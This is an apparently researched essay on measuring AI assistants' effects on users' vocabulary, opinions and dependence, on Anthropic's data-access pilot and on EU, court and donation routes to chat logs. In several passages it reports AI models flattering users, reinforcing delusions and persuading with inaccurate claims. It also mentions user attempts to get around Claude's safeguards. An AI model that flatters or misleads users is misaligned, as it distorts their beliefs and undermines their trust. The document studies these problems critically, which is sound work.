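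New users who arrived with a new version could produce such a bend. Qiu and colleagues therefore analysed the most active 1% of users separately, adjusting for who they were and for other factors. Diversity fell after version changes on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

A new model version can also change what people ask for. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports that, in a larger edition of WildChat, requests to generate text rose from 23% to 55% of tasks between March 2023 and August 2024, while simple factual questions fell by about half. If a new version is better at writing stories, users may ask for similar stories more often without changing their minds about anything.

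The study's biggest weakness is that it measured the subjects people discussed, not their opinions. Two people who write opposite essays about immigration mention many of the same concepts. A population could score as less diverse while becoming bitterly divided over a few issues, or score as more diverse because it discussed a wider range of subjects, even if everyone agreed about them.

The study is therefore suggestive evidence that users' messages changed when the models did, but very weak evidence that users' beliefs changed. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage and propose randomised trials. Outsiders could run one with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some of its users.

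### Words that AI favours

Researchers have much clearer evidence that AI has changed people's vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more than people did, so researchers could watch those words spread. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2024) identified 379 words that had become unusually common in biomedical abstracts.

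Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used these words to estimate how many papers had help from AI. If *q* is the share of papers that contain a word, and *p* is the share expected from the trend before ChatGPT, then:

$$\text{share of papers with AI help} \ge \frac{q - p}{1 - p}$$

For example, half of the abstracts from December 2025 contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. At least 17/67, or 25%, of the abstracts therefore had help from AI. By combining many words, the researchers estimated that 89% of full papers had help from AI.

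This assumes that scientists' own vocabulary would have followed the earlier trend. It is also mainly evidence of how people produce text, since an AI model can put "delve" into a paper whose author never uses the word. The estimate for 2025 was 85% in South Korea and 28% in the UK, which suggests that many authors want help with their English. But in passages of equal length from December 2025, signs of AI were about twice as common in Discussion sections (68%) as in Methods sections (32%). Authors interpret their results in the Discussion, so AI may have influenced some of their conclusions, but word counts can't show whether it did.

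Speech is better evidence of a change in people themselves. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of AI were becoming more common in talks at machine learning conferences, though speakers may have used AI to write their scripts. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since expanded *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) to cover 824,634 podcast episodes that software classified as unscripted, with data up to April 2026.

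One study compared the use of each word that ChatGPT favours with a baseline built from other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its baseline 13 to 18 months after the release (95% range 22% to 63%). It later fell to 15% below the baseline. Newer models use the word less, and people may have started to avoid it once it became known as a sign of AI writing.

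Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". Three minutes after the game, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of descriptions and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

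People can therefore pick up habits from an assistant without realising it, which is a good reason to distrust anyone's assurance that AI hasn't influenced them. But saying "mug" instead of "cup" takes no effort and doesn't commit the speaker to anything. A man who has opposed nuclear power for twenty years has reasons for his view, and probably friends who share it. He could start saying "delve" within a week and still oppose nuclear power.

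### How far a conversation can move an opinion

Persuasion experiments measure opinions directly, so they better indicate how large a belief shift might be. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with an AI model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted ratings by almost 12 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

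Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for longer. Among those who answered again 5 to 10 months later, AI had initially moved opinions by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained (95% range 0.4 to 3.3). Human persuaders, who included champion debaters, had initially moved opinions by 7.3 points, and the 0.4 that remained was not distinguishable from zero.

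Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that most of an effect fades within weeks but a little of it lasts. If people had kept losing 60% of the effect every month, almost nothing would have been left after ten months. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and participants.

These effects are probably larger than those of a typical conversation, since most assistants don't try to win people over to one side of a political issue. A finding from logs that ordinary chats move opinions by 30 points would deserve a lot of suspicion. But people may return to the same assistant hundreds of times. Ten conversations could move opinions by 19 points if each added another 1.9, or by only about 2 if the later ones repeated the same arguments. Neither set of experiments tested whether the effects add up, which matters more for society than the size of the first effect.

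The experiments also give little reason to expect people to adopt only the true claims. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The number of false claims a persuader made was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05).

National opinion polls could miss even a lasting shift. Pew found that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information in October 2026. If AI had moved all of those people's views by 1.9 points in the same direction, the average for all adults would change by only 0.15 points. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of nearly 1 point, more than six times the shift.

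### When the whole population is exposed

Ideally, researchers would measure AI's effect on society by comparing today's society with the same society without AI. No such society exists, and people who avoid AI are a poor substitute because AI still affects them through friends who use it and articles written with it.

Even a randomised trial can't remove this indirect influence. Suppose AI has moved its users' opinions by 3 points and everyone else's by 1. A trial comparing the two groups would measure an effect of only 2 points, however many people took part, because the 1-point shift they share cancels out.

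Comparing the present with the past would capture the shared effect, but also the effects of everything else that changed, including who uses AI. A ban or an outage provides a cleaner comparison, but it usually lasts only hours or weeks, and people still remember what an assistant taught them when it goes offline.

Yakura and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing words instead of people. Anyone could encounter ChatGPT's language, but ChatGPT used only some words unusually often, so the other words showed roughly how word use would have changed without it. Researchers could study opinions the same way by comparing subjects on which an assistant's answers lean one way with subjects on which they don't.

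### A trial that could detect dependence

A trial could avoid putting off the most dependent people by letting everyone keep using AI but varying which judgements they make without it. For a year, a random half of the participants would assess contracts unaided and use AI freely to assess health claims, while the other half would do the reverse.

Everyone would take tests of both skills without AI, at the start and every six months. They might look for the unfair clause in an unfamiliar lease, or for a claim in a news article that its source doesn't support. If AI weakens judgement, then over time each group should do worse than the other on the skill it used AI for.

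A separate test would measure whether people check what AI tells them. Participants would receive an AI assessment of a lease. Researchers would add a mistake to some of the assessments and explain it afterwards. A person who accepts the correct assessments and questions the flawed ones is relying on AI sensibly, however often she uses it.

Usage data would show whether participants kept to their assignments, and could also show which signs of dependence to take seriously. Each month, software would record whether each participant asked for verdicts, asked for reasons or challenged an answer. If participants who stopped asking for reasons then did worse on the tests, but those who asked for more verdicts didn't, companies would know to look in their wider logs for users who stop asking for reasons.

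About 3,100 people would have to finish the trial for it to detect a small effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. If 40% dropped out, researchers would need to recruit about 5,200. Participants would have to let researchers link their conversations to their test scores, and report any other assistants they used. The trial could still miss a general loss of the habit of checking, because that would lower both scores in both groups. A third group that made both kinds of judgement without AI would reveal this loss, if enough people were willing to join.

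### A trial that could detect belief shifts

A company could study belief shifts when it releases a new model. Before the release, it would test the old and new models on many subjects and pick some on which their answers differ and some on which they don't. For example, the new model might emphasize the low emissions of nuclear power more than the old one does but give the same answers about rent control.

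The company would then give the new model to a random half of the participants for three months while the others kept the old one. It would survey everyone about both subjects before the trial, at the end and a year later. If the assistant's answers shape beliefs, the two groups' views should diverge on nuclear power but not on rent control. Since the company would offer either model to the public anyway, neither group would get a version designed to manipulate them.

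Few people would bring up nuclear power unprompted, so the researchers would have to invite both halves to discuss it, perhaps once a month and in any way they liked. Software would record only how often each person discussed it. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 30, detecting a difference of 1.9 points would take about 3,900 people in each half. But 1.9 points is the effect that remained months after a conversation with a model that was trying to persuade. The effects of two ordinary models might differ by 1 point or less, and detecting 1 point would take about 14,000 people in each half.

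This trial would miss effects on people who don't use the assistant. To measure those effects, the company could release the new model early in randomly chosen regions and survey residents there, whether or not they use AI. That would take dozens of regions, because surveying more people in each one can't make up for having only a few regions. This design would still miss any influence that spread nationwide, for example through newspapers.

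## Who may study the data and who can check the findings

An AI company that studies its own usage data chooses the questions, runs the software and decides what to publish. It also has a financial interest in the answers. Evidence that its assistant makes people dependent on it could lead to lawsuits and new laws, while a reassuring result could help the company sell subscriptions.

Published results can mislead even if every figure in them is correct. Suppose a company studies dependence in ten ways, finds a worrying trend in three of them and publishes only the other seven. Readers would draw the wrong conclusion. Rewording questions can also bias results, in a less obvious way. If a company keeps rewording each question until the results look plausible, it may reword questions that make its assistant look bad more than questions that make it look good.

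Companies publish some unwelcome results. Anthropic researchers, for example, helped show that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that might distort their beliefs. That is evidence of good faith, but outsiders can't tell how many similar findings remain unpublished.

### How Anthropic's pilot worked

In its 2026 pilot, Anthropic let outsiders choose the questions but kept control of the data. It began working with the Stanford and Oxford labs and METR in February. It chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to handle the problems of a first attempt. This was sensible for a pilot, but researchers who value their relationship with a company may hesitate to embarrass it.

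Each group wrote a proposal and a set of facets, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped put the facets into a form the software could use and checked the proposals for legal risk. Anthropic says it did not steer the groups towards flattering results. The groups tested their facets on WildChat and revised them, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then ran the analysis on its own servers and paid for it.

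Anthropic's staff read every cluster before handing over the results, and the Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what to share. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a first draft. Anthropic asked for some corrections to their descriptions of how Anthropic Insights works. It published the exact results the researchers had received, so anyone can repeat their calculations.

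The contracts let Anthropic review the work on only four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The researchers were otherwise free to publish findings Anthropic might not like.

These are good terms, because the research would be nearly worthless if the company could veto unwelcome findings. But "research accuracy" is open to interpretation. If a group reported that a new model flattered people more, Anthropic could object that the facet didn't measure flattery. Nothing suggests that it used its rights this way in the pilot. An independent referee for such disputes would still be useful, especially if the programme expands to researchers more critical of the company.

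Anthropic also put METR in touch with its own economics team, which was studying a similar question about coding. Anthropic believes this improved both teams' work, and it probably did. But two teams that advise each other are less useful as independent checks on each other's results.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic altered or removed a small share of the clusters:

| Group | Clusters affected | Conversations in those clusters |
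|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out the facet that Anthropic removed entirely because of a suspected mistake in its wording.

These gaps could hardly change a finding about common behaviour. Suppose a behaviour appears in 10% of conversations in the clusters that Stanford received intact. Even if every conversation in the affected clusters involved it, the true share would be only about 14%. But if a behaviour appears in 0.1% of conversations in the intact clusters, the true share could in theory be over 4%, more than 40 times as high.

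The worst case is very unlikely for research on dependence, because Anthropic mainly withheld descriptions of how people got around Claude's safeguards. It also told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. The missing descriptions are a much bigger obstacle to studying how well those safeguards work.

### What outsiders still can't verify

Outsiders have to trust that Anthropic drew the sample at random, ran the software as described and applied the labels correctly. The labels are the most worrying of these, because nobody outside can compare them with the conversations. Claude also labels its own behaviour. If it mistakes flattery for kindness when it talks to users, it may make the same mistake when it classifies those conversations.

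Readers without access to the conversations can still use the published results to see that Anthropic's summary overstated the share of consequential work, but they can't tell whether a label is wrong.

Outside researchers could check the labels too if some Claude users donated their conversations. Anthropic would run a study's final facets on the donated conversations, and the researchers would compare the resulting labels with the text. If they checked 200 randomly chosen conversations and found 10% of the labels wrong, they would know the error rate among the donated conversations to within about 4 percentage points. The rate for other users might differ, but this would still be far better than no check.

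Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive by the standards of an AI lab, and hasn't decided how far it can expand it. The main expense was probably skilled staff time for legal review and reading thousands of clusters, rather than computing. At Clio's 2024 prices, answering 17 questions (facets) about each of 250,000 short conversations would cost roughly $1,900, even if the model had to reread each conversation for every facet. Newer models and longer conversations might raise this several times over. Anthropic could save some staff time by approving a standard set of facets once and letting many groups use them.

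### Other ways to get the data

Researchers don't have to rely on a company's goodwill. In 2024 the policy researcher Gabriel Nicholas argued for giving researchers access to AI usage data in *Grounding AI Policy*. The main routes differ a lot in what they offer:

| Route | Independence from the company | Detail | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Researchers choose the questions, but Anthropic chooses the researchers and runs the software | Cluster descriptions and percentages | Researchers never see conversations |
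| Public datasets | Complete | Full text, with little about the users | Readers may recognise someone |
| Donated conversations | High | Full histories, which researchers can link to surveys | Donors agree, but the people they mention don't |
| EU access rights | A regulator approves the researchers, but the company supplies the data | Still unclear for chatbots | Applicants must meet security standards |
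| Court orders | A judge decides, but only the parties to the lawsuit benefit | Full text without obvious identifiers | Users have no choice, but the court restricts access |

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are the easiest to use and check, but their conversations are old and come from unusual websites. Donated conversations can be more recent. Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people, which shows that donations can reach a useful scale.

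Data donation is especially promising for research on dependence on AI. A donor could provide records from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so researchers would see whether she checked one assistant's answer with another. They could also test how well she reads a lease without an assistant's help. But people may delete their most embarrassing conversations before donating, and the most dependent people may not want to take part. A thousand donors would also include only about one person with a problem that affects 1 in 1,000 users.

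### Access rights under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in this category on 31 August 2026 (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had disclosed about 159 million monthly EU users of its search function. The extra duties for this category apply to ChatGPT by January 2027 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

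*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two ways researchers can get data under Article 40 of the DSA. Coimisiún na Meán is the Irish regulator, which is also responsible for ChatGPT. Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask a company directly for data already publicly accessible, such as public posts. This could help them collect ChatGPT's answers, but probably not users' conversations, which are private. Under Article 40(4), a regulator can approve, or "vet", researchers and request internal data on their behalf.

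It's unclear whether the second route covers ordinary chats. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web, but many conversations involve no search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, interprets the decision as covering only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. They point out that the Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network and not private messaging.

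If Stan is right, researchers could study how ChatGPT uses web sources to answer questions about an election, but not a man's evening conversations with it about nuclear power. The law's purpose supports the broader reading, because the risks OpenAI must assess include effects on users' mental well-being and on elections. People who become attached to ChatGPT probably do so by talking to it, whether or not it searches the web.

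The vetted route has been slow even for services that it clearly covers. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) cites a talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that none had been approved by mid-September. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request, which fits Weller's account better.

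Applicants have to show that they are studying a risk to EU society, have no commercial interests, can keep the data secure and can't get the data elsewhere. They also have to apply separately for each platform, so comparing several assistants would take several approvals. One team applied for TikTok data on the day the system opened in October 2025 and learned about 80 working days later that it had failed five of the seven conditions, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Among other things, the team hadn't shown in enough detail that it was independent of commercial interests.

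Some of this is reasonable caution, since an approved researcher could receive very sensitive data. Regulators were also learning a new procedure. Once a request is approved, companies have a strong reason to cooperate, because they can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. But a doctoral student with three years of funding could easily spend one of those years waiting.

Even a successful applicant depends on the company to extract the data. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* reports that Victor Alamercery of the Commission acknowledged in November that researchers need to cross-check what platforms give them. Researchers also must request data without knowing what exists. The law requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described the catalogues so far as superficial.

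The most useful data to request from OpenAI might be the results of product tests rather than conversations. Companies routinely give different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare what happens. Alliancy reports that the vetted route can cover the results of such tests. If OpenAI has already tested a version of ChatGPT that flatters people less, the results might show whether those users challenged its answers more often. That would be evidence about cause and effect, and researchers would need only averages for each group.

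### Logs disclosed in court

Newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have won access to far more text than academics have. A court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, 80 times as many as in each of Anthropic's pilot studies. OpenAI had selected them at random from conversations held between December 2022 and November 2024, excluding those of business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

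OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judges rejected this offer and OpenAI's privacy objections. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order that restricts how the parties can use the material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output.

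The newspapers' lawyers have a random sample of ChatGPT conversations covering two years, which they can search for copied articles. The sample would also be very valuable for studying how people's use of ChatGPT changed, but the protective order would probably prevent the lawyers from sharing it with psychologists.

The orders show that a court can accept such disclosure when only a few people see the data and they face penalties for misusing it. Researchers could work under similar rules, for example on a company's computers with no way to copy the text. The privacy risk would still be greater than if they saw only clusters, because even redacted conversations can identify people.

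### Whether users have agreed to be studied

OpenAI's privacy policy lists research as one of the ways it uses conversations, so people who accept the policy have been given notice. In the EU, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. Users may still not have agreed to be studied in any meaningful sense.

The best argument for studying conversations without asking each user is that no one outside the company can find certain harms. Suppose an assistant reinforces delusions in one user in a thousand. Each family might see one strange case, but only the company has the records to notice a pattern. If it studied only people who gave permission, it could miss those who were most ashamed or most attached to the assistant. Software already scans conversations for misuse, so counting delusions as well intrudes only slightly more. Anthropic also argues that sharing no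 data would leave the world "navigating this technological change blind".

Few people read privacy policies, and those who do are unlikely to guess that "research" could include software rating how lonely they sound. WildChat and the OpenAI–MIT trial show that proper consent is possible. METR's sample came from people who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, which isn't the same as letting an outside organisation study their working habits. Conversations also contain information about people who never agreed to any terms, such as a man whose wife asks Claude whether to leave him.

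The two sides partly disagree about what the harm is. If the harm is that someone might learn a user's secrets, reporting only on large groups, careful review and differential privacy can make that risk very small. But if it is wrong to examine people's private thoughts without permission, these protections don't help, because the software has already examined their conversations before anyone publishes a result.

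Most people would probably object much less to a count of tax questions than to a two-year record of their emotional state. A privacy policy seems a reasonable basis for the count, as long as users can opt out. Companies should ask users for consent before keeping a record of their emotional state or linking their conversations to a survey about their lives.

The results could still be useful if people were allowed to opt out. Suppose 5% of users opt out, and 4% of them are emotionally dependent on the assistant, compared with 1% of everyone else. The company would measure 1% when the true figure is 1.15%. The error would be much larger if half of all users opted out, so companies should publish the share who opt out.

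### Confiding less, and surveillance

When Anthropic introduced Clio, it acknowledged that some users might find the system invasive and trust AI assistants less. It responded by describing the system publicly instead of using it in secret. This is more honest, but more people then know about the analysis and may hold back. For example, someone who can't bring himself to tell a doctor about his drinking might not tell an assistant either.

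If people confide less, the research also becomes less accurate. Suppose 1% of users discuss suicidal thoughts with an assistant, and half of them stop doing so after reading that software classifies their conversations. The measured rate would fall to 0.5%, and the company might conclude that its users were doing better. It could test for this effect by checking whether conversations about health and relationships fell after a widely reported event, such as the order to hand over 20 million logs, while conversations about cooking didn't.

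Critics' strongest argument about surveillance is that automated analysis makes it cheap. Reading a million conversations used to take an enormous number of people, which protected users even when the law didn't. At Clio's 2024 prices, a company could summarise and cluster a million short conversations for less than $500. If a government ordered a company to list every account that had asked about a banned protest, the company could no longer object that the search was impractical. Anthropic's safety version of Clio already lets authorised staff trace results to accounts.

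Anthropic can reply that it needs this version to enforce its rules. Banning the research also wouldn't remove the capability, since any company with a language model and stored conversations could build a similar tool. This argument supports publishing research, but it does little to justify keeping conversations for longer, because a government can't search conversations that the company has deleted.

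The best studies of dependence on AI would carry some of the greatest privacy risks because they need to follow the same people for years. A company could delete the conversations and keep only monthly labels, but a list of accounts marked "emotionally reliant" would still be valuable to a blackmailer, an insurer or the police. To reduce this risk, the company could store the labels under random codes and have an independent body, such as a university, hold the key that matches codes to accounts. The company would then need that body's help to add each month's labels. Destroying the key when the study ends would make it much harder to trace the labels to anyone.
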